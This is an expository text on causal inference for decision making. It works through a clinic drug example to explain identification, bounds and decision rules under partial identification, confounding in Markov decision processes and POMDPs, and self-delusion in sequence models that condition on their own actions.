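| Test result | Apparent utility with drug | Apparent utility without | True utility with drug | True utility without |
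|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 46.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 39.1 |
| Negative | 65.0 | 78.5 | 71.7 | 74.4 |

According to the apparent figures, the doctor should never prescribe, but that policy yields an expected utility of 55, compared with 61.25 for the best policy.

### What if the graph is wrong?

The analyst is not given a causal graph and has to assume one. Complete algorithms require knowing every arc, which Wu and Robeva give as a reason to keep developing simpler criteria that require less. The back-door criterion, for example, requires knowing that $Z$ blocks the back-door paths, but not how the members of $Z$ affect one another. The standard results also assume that records are independent draws from one distribution, a restriction that Rabel and Runge (2026) aim to remove in *Symmetries and Causality*.

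Data can refute some graphs. If the doctors chose treatments from the test result alone, then treatment should be independent of severity among patients with the same result, and a sample that included severity could show that it is not. But data often can't confirm the assumptions that matter most. For example, the three-variable front-door graph is compatible with every possible distribution of act, mediator and outcome, because the hidden cause could be an exact copy of the act, and the outcome could depend on the mediator and the copy in whatever way fits the data.

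The analyst can't tell from the records for the clinic's second drug whether the drug also affects recovery directly. If she adds an arc from drug to recovery, the effect is no longer identifiable. The same records also fit a model with no confounding, in which the drug harms patients directly and the recovery rates under intervention are 0.38 with the drug and 0.62 without it. Suppose she gives probability $p$ to the original front-door model and $1-p$ to this one. Prescribing has expected utility $53p+33(1-p)$ and withholding has $42p+62(1-p)$, so she should prescribe only if $p$ exceeds 0.725. She has to get $p$ from pharmacology or an experiment, because the records are equally likely under both models.

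A fourth variable, called an "anchor", can sometimes help test the front-door assumptions. Graphs with hidden variables may imply Verma constraints, which are equalities that the data must satisfy but that aren't ordinary conditional independences. *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) shows that the front-door assumptions hold if a particular Verma constraint holds between the anchor and the outcome. It also proposes ways to test the constraint with finite samples. Such a test can miss a violation when the sample is small, so passing it supports the assumptions but doesn't prove them.

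Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What Should We Measure Next?*, treat the graph as a draft that the analyst can refine. They start from the simplest case in which the effect can't be computed from observational data, $X\to Y$ with $X\leftrightarrow Y$. If the analyst can observe the common causes that the double-headed arc stands for, the back-door formula applies. If she can observe the mediators that the arrow stands for, the front-door formula applies. Neither refinement further restricts the distribution of the original variables, so data on those variables that fit the draft can neither contradict nor support the refinement. The new variable must also have no hidden confounders of its own, which the analyst has to judge from her knowledge of the subject.

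Refining an arc makes the effect identifiable exactly when that arc belongs to every hedge for the effect. Väänänen and colleagues use this fact to search for useful measurements, and checked every unidentifiable effect of one variable on another in graphs with two to six variables, counting only graphs in which every variable is an ancestor of the outcome. There were more than 469 million cases. The table gives the percentage in which refining a single arc was enough:

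| Variables | Only mediators work | Only common causes work | Either works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.4 | 7.7 | 69.2 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 11.3 | 45.2 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 29.0 | 11.3 | 27.4 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 31.0 | 9.1 | 15.2 | 44.8 |

These percentages count every graph equally, and the graphs researchers draw may be quite different. Still, among graphs with six variables, cases where only mediators worked were more than three times as common as cases where only common causes did, so an analyst who looks only for confounders will miss many chances to compute the effect. Where neither works, she can measure several things at once, run an experiment, or settle for bounds on the effect.

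## How should one choose when the data do not fix the effect?

When an effect is not identifiable, the data can still rule out some of its values. Economists call an effect partially identified if the data and the stated assumptions confine it to a range narrower than the logically possible one but wider than a single point. The decision maker then has bounds on each act's expected utility. If the bounds overlap, she needs a rule for choosing.

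### Bounds that need no assumption about the doctors

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, treats the problem as one of missing data. Each patient receives one treatment, so nobody observes how that patient would have fared with the other. Let $q_a$ be the recovery rate that act $a$ would have produced among the patients who did not receive it. Then

$$P(y\mid do(a))=P(y\mid a)\,P(a)+q_a\,[1-P(a)]$$

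The records supply every term except $q_a$, which must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds that Manski first derived in 1990:

$$P(y\mid a)\,P(a)\ \le\ P(y\mid do(a))\ \le\ P(y\mid a)\,P(a)+1-P(a)$$

The width of the interval is the share of patients who did not receive the act. More records of the same kind do not narrow it.

In the clinic with severity unrecorded, half of the patients took the drug and 56% of them recovered, compared with 70% of the others:

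| | Known part | Possible recovery rates | Possible utilities | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.78 | 23 to 73 | 60 |
| No drug | 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 35 to 85 | 55 |

The drug's effect on the recovery rate therefore lies between $0.28-0.85=-0.57$ and $0.78-0.35=0.43$. With two acts and a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 1 wide, half the width of the logically possible range from −1 to 1. It always includes zero, because any set of records is compatible with every patient having the same outcome under either treatment.

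Bounds settle a choice when one act dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good in every case the data allow and better in some. If the clinic's drug cost more than 43 units, withholding it would dominate, since even the most favourable effect would not cover the cost. At the actual cost of 5 units, neither act dominates.

### What each decision rule recommends

Maximin picks the act with the best worst case. The worst case is 23 with the drug and 35 without it, so the clinic withholds the drug.

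The regret of an act is the utility lost by choosing it instead of the best act available in the same circumstances, and minimax regret picks the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. Prescribing could lose up to $85-23=62$ units and withholding up to $73-35=38$, so the clinic again withholds. With two acts, the rule picks the one whose interval has the higher midpoint, here 60 for withholding against 48 for prescribing. The minimax-regret policy in *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) also depends on the midpoint of the bounds.

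If the clinic may treat a random fraction $f$ of its patients, the largest regret is $62f$ if the drug is the worse act and $38(1-f)$ if it is the better one. These are equal at $f=0.38$, so under minimax regret the clinic treats 38% of patients, and its regret is at most 23.6. Manski defends such splitting as a form of diversification. Splitting would also give the clinic a randomised comparison to learn from, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

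A Bayesian puts a probability distribution over the unknown rates and maximises expected utility. Only the means of $q_{\text{drug}}$ and $q_{\text{no drug}}$ matter. Prescribing the drug has expected utility $23+50\,E[q_{\text{drug}}]$ and withholding it has $35+50\,E[q_{\text{no drug}}]$, so she prescribes if the first mean exceeds the second by more than 0.24. With a uniform prior on each rate, the means are equal and she withholds the drug. The true rates, 0.74 and 0.40, differ by 0.34, so prescribing would have been the better choice.

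All these answers cost something. Withholding loses 5 units per patient relative to the best act, and treating 38% of patients yields 56.9, a loss of 3.1. But the recommendations are sensitive to even a modest assumption. Suppose pharmacologists are confident that the drug does not lower the recovery rate of either the patients who took it or those who did not. Then $q_{\text{drug}}$ is at least 0.70 and $q_{\text{no drug}}$ at most 0.56, which narrows the utilities to 58 to 73 with the drug and 35 to 63 without it. The intervals still overlap, but every rule now favours treatment:

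| Rule | No assumptions | Drug does not lower recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Withhold | Treat |
| Minimax regret, same act for everyone | Withhold | Treat |
| Minimax regret, randomisation allowed | Treat 38% | Treat 88% |
| Bayesian, uniform over the remaining range | Withhold | Treat |

In this example, the choice of assumption matters more than the choice of rule. But conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

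### Narrowing the bounds with an instrument

An instrument is a variable that is associated with which act people receive, is independent of the hidden confounders, and can affect the outcome only through the act. Manski's example is the identity of a patient's clinician. Suppose three clinicians' records bound the survival rate under some treatment at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If their patients would respond alike, the true rate must lie in all three intervals, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The second interval sets the upper limit and the third sets the lower, so the first doesn't narrow the range further, even though it is the shortest.

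Intersecting intervals in this way doesn't always use all the information. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, show how to get the tightest possible bounds when the instrument, the act and the outcome each have two values. Their invented example concerns PeptAid, an antacid whose marketer mails free samples to a random 10% of a city's households. Researchers then record who takes it and who develops an ulcer:

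| | Took it, ulcer | Took it, no ulcer | Did not take it, ulcer | Did not take it, no ulcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received a sample | 14% | 17% | 67% | 2% |
| Received no sample | 32% | 32% | 4% | 32% |

Overall, 50% of people who took PeptAid developed ulcers, compared with 26% of those who did not, so conditioning makes it look harmful. Intersecting the no-assumption bounds for the two rows gives an ulcer rate of 32% to 68% if everyone took PeptAid and 67% to 68% if nobody did. The effect could be anything from a fall of 36 percentage points to a rise of 1, so these bounds do not determine whether to take PeptAid.

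Tracking where the same kind of person would appear in each row gives tighter bounds. Without a sample, people whom PeptAid would save from an ulcer either take it and stay well or go without it and get an ulcer, so they make up at most $32+4=36\%$ of the population. Among people who received samples, $14+67=81\%$ developed ulcers, so at least $81-36=45\%$ of the population would get an ulcer even with PeptAid. A similar argument lowers the upper limit on this share from 68% to 52%. PeptAid thus reduces the ulcer rate by between 15 and 23 points, and if ulcers are all that matters, everyone should take it.

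Balke and Pearl automate this reasoning with a linear program. Its unknowns are the population shares of 16 types of people. These types match the 16 states in the physician's problem, with the free sample replacing the recommendation. The program computes the smallest and largest effects possible with shares that reproduce the eight percentages in the table.

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) re-examines a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol drug, with 337 participants, using random assignment as the instrument. Nobody in the placebo group took the drug, and 8.1% of them saw their cholesterol fall by at least 28 points, so 8.1% is the rate without the drug. In the other group, 38.8% did not take the drug they were assigned, so the rate if everyone took it could be anywhere from 47.3% to 86.1%. The drug therefore raises the chance of such a fall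 by 39.2 to 78.0 percentage points. Pearl described the lower figure as guaranteed, but the paper points out that this ignores sampling error.

Instrument bounds can still be too wide to use. In a simulated example in *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023), the bounds include zero until the analyst accounts for observed covariates, which narrows them enough to exclude it. A comparison method in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) handles each group with the same covariate values separately. It intersects the bounds from every usable instrument, and uses Manski's interval for a group where no instrument is usable or the bounds contradict one another.

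The instrument conditions, as usually stated, describe only the observational distribution. To draw conclusions about an intervention, Dawid also requires that outcomes not depend on the regime, given the act and the confounders.

### Restoring identification with proxies

Measurements that reflect a hidden confounder can sometimes do more than narrow the bounds. Guo and colleagues review methods that recover the adjustment formula from two such proxies, $W$ and $Z$, without observing the confounder. The idea is to find a function $h$ of the act and one proxy that can stand in for the unknown recovery rates:

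$$P(y\mid a,z)=\sum_w h(a,w)\,P(w\mid a,z)\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(y\mid do(a))=\sum_w h(a,w)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the clinic did not record severity but did record the result of the severity test, which the doctors ignored, and whether each patient arrived by ambulance, as 60% of severe and 10% of mild patients do. The records for treated patients would show:

| Treated patients | Positive test | Recovered |
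|---|---|---|
| Arrived by ambulance | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| Arrived some other way | 64.8% | 60.8% |

Each row gives one equation. The first is $0.872\,h_+ + 0.128\,h_- = 0.512$, and solving the two equations gives $h_+\approx 0.457$ and $h_-\approx 0.886$. Since 55% of all patients test positive, the recovery rate under $do(\text{drug})$ is $0.55\times 0.457+0.45\times 0.886=0.65$, which is correct. The same steps for untreated patients give 0.55.

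The result depends on three assumptions. First, among equally ill patients, the test result must be unrelated to treatment and to how the patient arrived. Second, among equally ill patients who received the same treatment, how they arrived must be unrelated to recovery. Third, the proxies must vary enough with the hidden confounder, a condition called completeness. If mild and severe patients were equally likely to come by ambulance, the two equations would be the same and would not determine $h$. If the hidden confounder had three levels, two yes-or-no proxies could yield a definite but wrong answer. Guo and colleagues stress that completeness cannot be tested, so an analyst has to justify it using knowledge of the subject.

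### Which rule is right?

Manski argues for minimax regret on the ground that many decision makers have no credible basis for a probability distribution over what the data leave open. He criticises researchers who respond by adopting one convenient hypothesis and reporting an exact answer. Maximin avoids that mistake but ranks acts only by their worst possible outcomes, not by how much better another act would have been. He also prefers regret to the significance tests that medical researchers use to choose treatments. These usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10–20% chance of wrongly rejecting it, regardless of how harmful each error would be. With sample data and two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the loss from doing so.

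A Bayesian can reply that a prior handles the decision maker's ignorance like any other uncertainty. Dawid assumes that a probability distribution can always represent the agent's uncertainty, and Balke and Pearl note that a prior over the causal mechanisms replaces their bounds with exact probabilities. The Bayesian can also object that minimax regret depends on implausible cases. The clinic's figure of 62 comes from a world in which the drug would have killed or failed to cure every untreated patient, although 70% of them recovered without it, and every treated patient would have recovered if left alone. No doctor would take this world seriously, yet it counts fully in the calculation. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, acknowledges that such worst cases are often implausible and are a recognised weakness of the approach.

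The Bayesian answer depends on a part of the prior that data cannot correct. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) observe in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* that even infinite data may not identify the best act. Suppose one analyst expects $q_{\text{drug}}$ to exceed $q_{\text{no drug}}$ by 0.2 and another expects 0.3, whatever the observed recovery rates are. The first withholds the drug and the second prescribes it, and a million more records would not reduce their disagreement. If their priors tied the unknown rates to the observed ones, new records would change their estimates, but only through a link that the records cannot check.

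Minimax regret has its own difficulties when the decision maker must work from estimates. Montiel Olea and colleagues study choices between a new policy and the status quo when the data have normally distributed errors and only partially identify the policy's benefit. They prove that no decision rule is dominated by another, so dominance cannot narrow the choice of rule. Maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data. If the bounds are wide enough, infinitely many rules achieve the smallest maximum regret. All of them sometimes randomise, and they can lead to different decisions on the same data. Because governments often cannot randomise a policy, Montiel Olea and colleagues identify the rule among these that randomises least often. In an example where a country extrapolates from trials abroad, that rule can randomise only when the estimated bounds include both benefit and harm.

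Recent work makes the approach more practical but does not settle the dispute. Bounds such as Balke and Pearl's are the largest or smallest of several expressions, so they have kinks where one expression replaces another, and these complicate statistical approximations. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) derives approximately optimal minimax-regret choices that allow for them. It also cites research by Aradillas Fernández and colleagues on minimax regret over a set of priors. That criterion suits someone who can rule out some beliefs but cannot settle on one. Opocher suggests taking the worst case only over the possibilities that remain after the data are observed.

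An analyst can also report how strong an assumption would have to be to change the decision. Montiel Olea and colleagues calculate the largest amount of hidden confounding at which adopting the apparently better policy outright is still optimal. For the clinic, the corresponding figure is 0.24. The doctors should prescribe if they believe the untreated patients' recovery rate with the drug would have exceeded the treated patients' rate without it by more than that. Doctors who know they gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients have good reason to expect a large gap.

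## What do Markov decision processes assume about cause and effect?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and act. It is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to act. An MDP's probabilities look like conditional probabilities, but a planner uses them to predict what would happen if the agent took a given act.

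An MDP has a set of states, a set of acts, a distribution for the first state, and three further parts:

- The transition kernel $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes act $a$ in state $s$.
- The reward $R(s,a)$ is the average immediate utility of act $a$ in state $s$. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) lets the reward depend on the next state too, and $R(s,a)$ then averages over next states.
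- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay.

The value function of a policy $\pi$ gives the expected discounted total reward from each starting state:

$$V^\pi(s)=E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

After one step the agent faces the same kind of problem from a new state, so the value function satisfies the Bellman equation:

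$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

For the best policy, the maximum over acts replaces the average.

Suppose the clinic now sees its patients monthly. Each month an ill patient is severe or mild with equal probability, whatever happened before. Recovery is worth 100 and closes the case, and each month on the drug costs 5. Half of the patients who are still ill come back, regardless of severity, so $\gamma=0.5$. A doctor who doesn't know the severity gets $V=60+0.5\times 0.35\times V$, or 72.7, by always prescribing, and $V=55+0.5\times 0.45\times V$, or 71.0, by never prescribing. If more than about 65% of patients came back, never prescribing would be better, because a patient who did not recover this month would probably get another chance to recover.

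### The kernel as an intervention

An MDP unrolls into an influence diagram with a chance node $S_t$, a decision node $A_t$ and a utility node for each step. The state has an informational arc to the decision, and both have arcs to the utility node and to the next state. Once the planner chooses a policy, the probability of a sequence of states and acts is

$$P_\pi(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots)=P(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

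To compare two policies, the planner changes $\pi$ and keeps the kernel. That is correct only if the kernel describes what follows when the agent sets the act. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the equation for the best policy with interventions:

$$Q^*(s,a)=E[R\mid s,do(a)]+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,do(a))\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')$$

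Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking act $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

Estimating this kernel from records and then planning with it takes four causal assumptions, besides the Markov property itself:

1. The recorded state includes every common cause of the act and what follows it. This rules out doctors who prescribe on the basis of something missing from the records.
2. The kernel stays the same however the act was selected. This rules out a drug that works better when patients believe a doctor chose it for them personally.
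3. The policy affects the world only through the acts it selects. This rules out patients who hear that the clinic treats only severe cases and exaggerate their symptoms. The next section covers environments that respond to the policy itself.
4. The agent can set its act. If patients sometimes throw the pills away, the doctor's act is prescribing the drug, and the kernel must describe the effects of prescribing it.

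A planner who already knows the interventional kernel doesn't need the assumption about common causes, which matters only for learning the kernel from data.

In *Identifying the consequences of dynamic treatment strategies*, Dawid and Didelez (2010) distinguish two ways in which a kernel can stay the same. Under "stability", each new observation has the same distribution given the recorded past, whether the acts arose naturally or followed the strategy under study. "Extended stability" requires this only after the analyst adds the hidden variables to the past. The clinic satisfies extended stability because a severe patient on the drug recovers with probability 0.5 no matter who chose the treatment. If severity is missing from the records, the clinic no longer satisfies stability.

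### Learning from one's own acts and from a doctor's

An agent that acts only on the recorded state can learn the interventional kernel from its own data. Let $u$ stand for everything unrecorded that influences the next state. The agent's choice depends on $s$ and perhaps on a random number unrelated to $u$, so $P(a\mid s,u)=\pi(a\mid s)$. By Bayes' rule, the act then carries no information about $u$ beyond what $s$ already gives, and $P(u\mid s,a)=P(u\mid s)$. Therefore

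$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s,a)=\sum_u P(s'\mid s,a,u)\,P(u\mid s)=P(s'\mid s,do(a))$$

for every act that the agent sometimes takes in state $s$. The last step uses the assumption that the world responds in the same way however the act was selected. This is a case of Pearl's result that conditioning and intervening agree once the act's parents are known, which Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, apply to reinforcement learning.

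Reinforcement learning could manage without a do-operator partly because its researchers could try any act they liked. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these researchers have traditionally owned the simulators that produce their data. Economists, by contrast, mostly study choices that other people made for reasons the data don't record.

The clinic's records are of the economists' kind, because the doctors saw severity and mostly treated severe patients. If the records show only that a patient was ill, the step $P(u\mid s,a)=P(u\mid s)$ fails, since 80% of treated patients were severe compared with half of all patients. The logged recovery rate with the drug is 0.56 in place of 0.65, and the error carries through the Bellman equation:

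| | Always prescribe | Never prescribe |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly recovery rate in the logs | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Value computed from the logs | 65.4 | 82.4 |
| Monthly recovery rate under intervention | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| True value | 72.7 | 71.0 |

An agent that planned from these logs would stop prescribing. It would lose only 1.8 units per patient, but it would overestimate the value of its policy by more than 11.

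Testing the Markov property wouldn't reveal the problem. Severity varies independently from month to month, so 56% of treated patients in the logs recover regardless of what happened to them earlier. The logs therefore fit a valid MDP, but its transition kernel is the wrong one for choosing acts. Bareinboim and colleagues give a two-state example in which the observational and interventional kernels lead to opposite policies. They also prove that when an MDP's graph allows hidden confounding, for any model there is another with the same logged transitions and rewards but different effects of acts. Conversely, models in which acts have the same effects can differ in their logged transitions and rewards, so an agent that has learned the effects of its own acts may still be unable to predict how another agent behaves.

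### Confounded MDPs

Researchers call a process like the clinic's a confounded MDP. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it with structural equations in which one hidden variable $u_t$ affects the logged act, the reward and the next state:

$$a_t=f_A(s_t,u_t),\qquad r_t=f_R(s_t,a_t,u_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f_S(s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

In *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), the underlying process is an ordinary MDP whose full state is the pair $(s,u)$. The policy to be learned, $\pi(a\mid s)$, depends only on $s_t$. Confounding arises because the behaviour policy may also depend on $u$, which is missing from the dataset.

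Definitions differ in how the hidden variable behaves over time. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) assumes "memoryless" confounding, meaning that $u_t$ is independent of earlier hidden variables and the recorded past, given the current state. Severity that varies independently from month to month fits this assumption. The assumption rules out confounders that earlier acts influence, such as organ damage from previous treatment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) drops this restriction. Its hidden context $z_t$ has its own transition kernel, $P(z_{t+1}\mid x_t,z_t,u_t)$, where $x_t$ is the observed state and $u_t$ now stands for the act.

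Some definitions also include assumptions that make it possible to recover the kernel. In *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (2022), the act first changes an intermediate state $m$, and the confounder affects the reward and next state but not $m$. The front-door conditions then hold within each recorded state. The paper uses two causal models of the same process, one for offline data, where the confounder influences the act, and one for online data, where it doesn't.

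### Hidden states and belief updating

Now suppose that a patient's severity stays the same for as long as the illness lasts, and that the doctor running the clinic cannot see it. "Ill" is no longer an adequate state, because patients who come back are severe more often than new ones. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers such cases. It adds to the MDP a set of observations and their probabilities given the hidden state and the latest act. The agent keeps a belief $b(z)$, a probability distribution over the hidden state $z$, and updates it after each act $a$ and new observation $o'$:

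$$b'(z')\propto P(o'\mid z',do(a))\sum_z P(z'\mid z,do(a))\,b(z)$$

The update conditions on the observation and treats the act as an intervention. If the doctor gives the drug and the patient comes back still ill, the probability of severe illness rises from 0.5 to $0.25/0.35$, or 0.71. If she withholds the drug and the patient comes back ill, it rises to 0.78. The act affects how much the doctor can learn from the patient's condition on return, but prescribing the drug is not itself evidence about how severe the illness is.

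Schulte and Poupart identify the step in the derivation that requires this. Let the history $h_t$ contain all observations up to time $t$ and all earlier acts. The update replaces $P(z_t\mid h_t,a_t)$ with $P(z_t\mid h_t)$, which is valid if the agent selects acts from its history alone. The history then plays the part of the adjustment set in the back-door criterion, because it contains everything that connects the act with the hidden state:

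$$P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,do(a_t))$$

Since the belief summarises what the history reveals about the hidden state, the agent can treat the current observation and belief together as the state of an ordinary MDP. Ignoring the history can lead to worse outcomes. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, the outcome is good only if the second act differs from the first state. A policy based only on the current state succeeds half of the time, while one that uses the first state always succeeds.

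An agent's own exploration therefore stays unconfounded even though the state is hidden. Many agents explore by taking a random act with some small probability and otherwise taking the act they currently rate highest. Neither the random number nor the highest-rated act depends on the hidden state except through the history. Schulte and Poupart base the lack of confounding on the agent's access to the causes of its own acts, so the agent must keep those causes in its data. If the doctor prescribes according to a test result and then deletes the result, her records become confounded.

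Another agent's logs differ from one's own when that agent saw more. Suppose a newcomer watches one of the clinic's original doctors, who can see severity, give the drug to a patient who comes back ill. The newcomer should put the probability of severe illness at 0.91, because the doctor's decision to prescribe is evidence of severity. If she had prescribed the drug herself without knowing the severity, and the patient came back ill, the probability would be 0.71. Recording the whole history doesn't remove the discrepancy. Among logged patients who took the drug in both months, the recovery rate in the second month is 0.51. If the newcomer prescribed in both months, it would be 0.59.

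Schulte and Poupart give a sporting example in which a player shoots only when close to the goal and uninjured. A coach who can't see injuries finds that half of the shots from close range score. If the coach ordered a shot without knowing the player's health, it would score a quarter of the time. For a policy of shooting on half of these occasions, ordinary conditioning gives a value of $1/3$, twice the correct $1/6$. They get the correct figure by taking a model that includes the player's health and its influence on shooting, then removing that influence. A coach with only match records would first have to justify such a model.

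Learning from others is safe when they had no private information. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, first trained on records of games between masters. The whole position in Go is visible on the board, so Schulte and Poupart count these records as unconfounded.

### The Bellman equation and the g-formula

Robins's g-formula also applies to a sequence of acts. It keeps the recorded probability of each observation given the past, and replaces the recorded probability of each act with the policy's own. Under the assumptions above, this gives the same recursion as the Bellman equation. Take the recorded history $h$ as the state and suppose that utility arrives only at the end. Dawid and Didelez compute the expected utility of a strategy by working backwards from the last stage, alternating between two averages:

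$$V^\pi(h)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,Q^\pi(h,a),\qquad Q^\pi(h,a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid h,a)\,V^\pi(h,a,o)$$

This is the Bellman equation with no intermediate rewards and $\gamma=1$. The analyst can add any intermediate rewards, with any discounting, to the final utility. If the Markov property also holds under intervention, the current state can replace the history, which makes the tables much smaller.

The Bellman equation by itself doesn't specify where $P(o\mid h,a)$ comes from. The g-formula takes it from observational data, and stability justifies this.

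Rawat translates between the two vocabularies. When the state is the recorded history, the behaviour policy's probability of an act is what statisticians call the propensity score. But calling a problem "off-policy" means only that the behaviour and target policies differ, so the analyst still has to justify the causal assumptions.

The data must also satisfy overlap, meaning they include every act the target policy might take after each history. An agent that is still exploring can fill a gap by trying the missing act.

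## What goes wrong when an agent treats its own actions as evidence?

A prescription from one of the clinic's original doctors was evidence that the patient was severely ill, but a newcomer's own prescription was not. A computer program trained on records of other people's behaviour can fail to make this distinction. Many such programs are sequence models, which take a series of items, such as words or acts and their results, and assign a probability to each possible next item. Once the program acts, its own acts join the series, and it may treat them as the same kind of evidence as the acts in the records.

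In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use two boxes to explain the error. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The records include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

A model trained on these records predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box probability 1/2. After the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

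Now let the model choose. It samples a box from its prediction of the expert's choice, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it then conditions on the pick as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain of finding the prize, whichever box it picked. Writing $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the pick, the correct probability is

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,a)=\tfrac12$$

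Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. The prize's location is a confounder in the records because it determines both the expert's act and the result, but it doesn't influence the model's coin toss. More records wouldn't help, since the expert found the prize in every one.

### Treating past acts as interventions

The remedy is to update beliefs as in a POMDP, with the model's own past acts as interventions. After an act $a$ and an observation $o$, the mistaken update and the correct one are

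$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence the act would have provided if the expert had chosen it. The model can still learn from the act's result. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, the second formula puts the prize in box 2. The first gives 0/0 because no expert opened a box with a frog in it.

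Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, had already proposed a general rule of this kind, the Bayesian control rule. The agent draws its next act from

$$P(a_{t+1}\mid do(a_1,\dots,a_t),\,o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

In practice, the agent can sample a hypothesis about the task from its current beliefs and then act as an expert would if that hypothesis were true, a procedure also called Thompson sampling. Ortega and Braun show that the agent's behaviour converges to that of the right expert under two conditions. One is related to ergodicity, which roughly means that early mistakes are not permanent. The other is that hypotheses the agent can never tell apart must lead to the same policy.

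The rule corrects the agent's beliefs but doesn't maximise expected utility. Ortega and Braun stress that their problem differs from the usual Bayes-optimal one. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the frog −1, and a third box always yields 0.9. An expert who knows where the prize is never opens the third box, so an agent following the rule never opens it either. It tosses its coin instead and gets 0 on average.

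Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator starts with a probability of 0.20 for each arm being best. After it pulls one arm once, the two ways of updating give that arm these probabilities:

| Result of the pull | Pull treated as the expert's act | Pull treated as an intervention |
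|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| No reward | 0.33 | 0.08 |

An imitator that conditions on its own pull becomes more confident in an arm that has just failed to give a reward, because it treats the pull as strong evidence that the arm is best, and this outweighs the missing reward. Without any rewards to learn from, it would eventually become certain that one arm is best, and would be right only a fifth of the time.

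In two of the three simulated runs with conditioning, the imitator mostly repeated a wrong arm. One run ended with 18 pulls in a row of the same wrong arm, of which only four paid out. All three runs with interventions ended mostly on the best arm. (The runs with conditioning repeat an arm more often than the stated 60% would lead one to expect, perhaps because the simulation left out the expert's errors when choosing acts.)

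### Training a model to make the distinction

In a conversation, a language model's words are acts and the user's words are observations. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to talking about cheeseburgers. It has treated its own sentence as if someone who knew the menu had written it. If developers add a model's output to its training data, retraining can reinforce its mistakes. The error matters less when the user's messages supply most of the information the model lacks.

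A model cannot apply the do-operator to a sequence of words without a causal model of how the words arose. Ortega and colleagues propose building the distinction into training instead. For observations, the model predicts what comes next and pays a penalty for giving it a low probability. They call this factual teaching. For acts, they use counterfactual teaching:

1. The model gives a probability for each act the expert might take.
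2. It samples its own act from those probabilities, and that act goes into its history.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what she would have done.
4. The model pays a penalty for giving the expert's act a low probability, whatever act it took itself.

In the two-box game, the model's picks during training are unrelated to the prize's location. About half of them reveal a frog, so the model learns to predict a prize with probability 1/2 after its own picks. In DAgger, an earlier algorithm, an expert also labels situations that the learner has reached. DAgger was designed to prepare the learner for situations missing from the demonstrations, whereas here the expert's labels are needed even with unlimited demonstrations.

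This training needs an expert who can respond to the model's actions. Recorded demonstrations don't show what would have happened after a different action, and a second recording that starts with that action may come from a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues left this problem open in 2021, but suggested that a solution needs explicit assumptions about the hidden variables.

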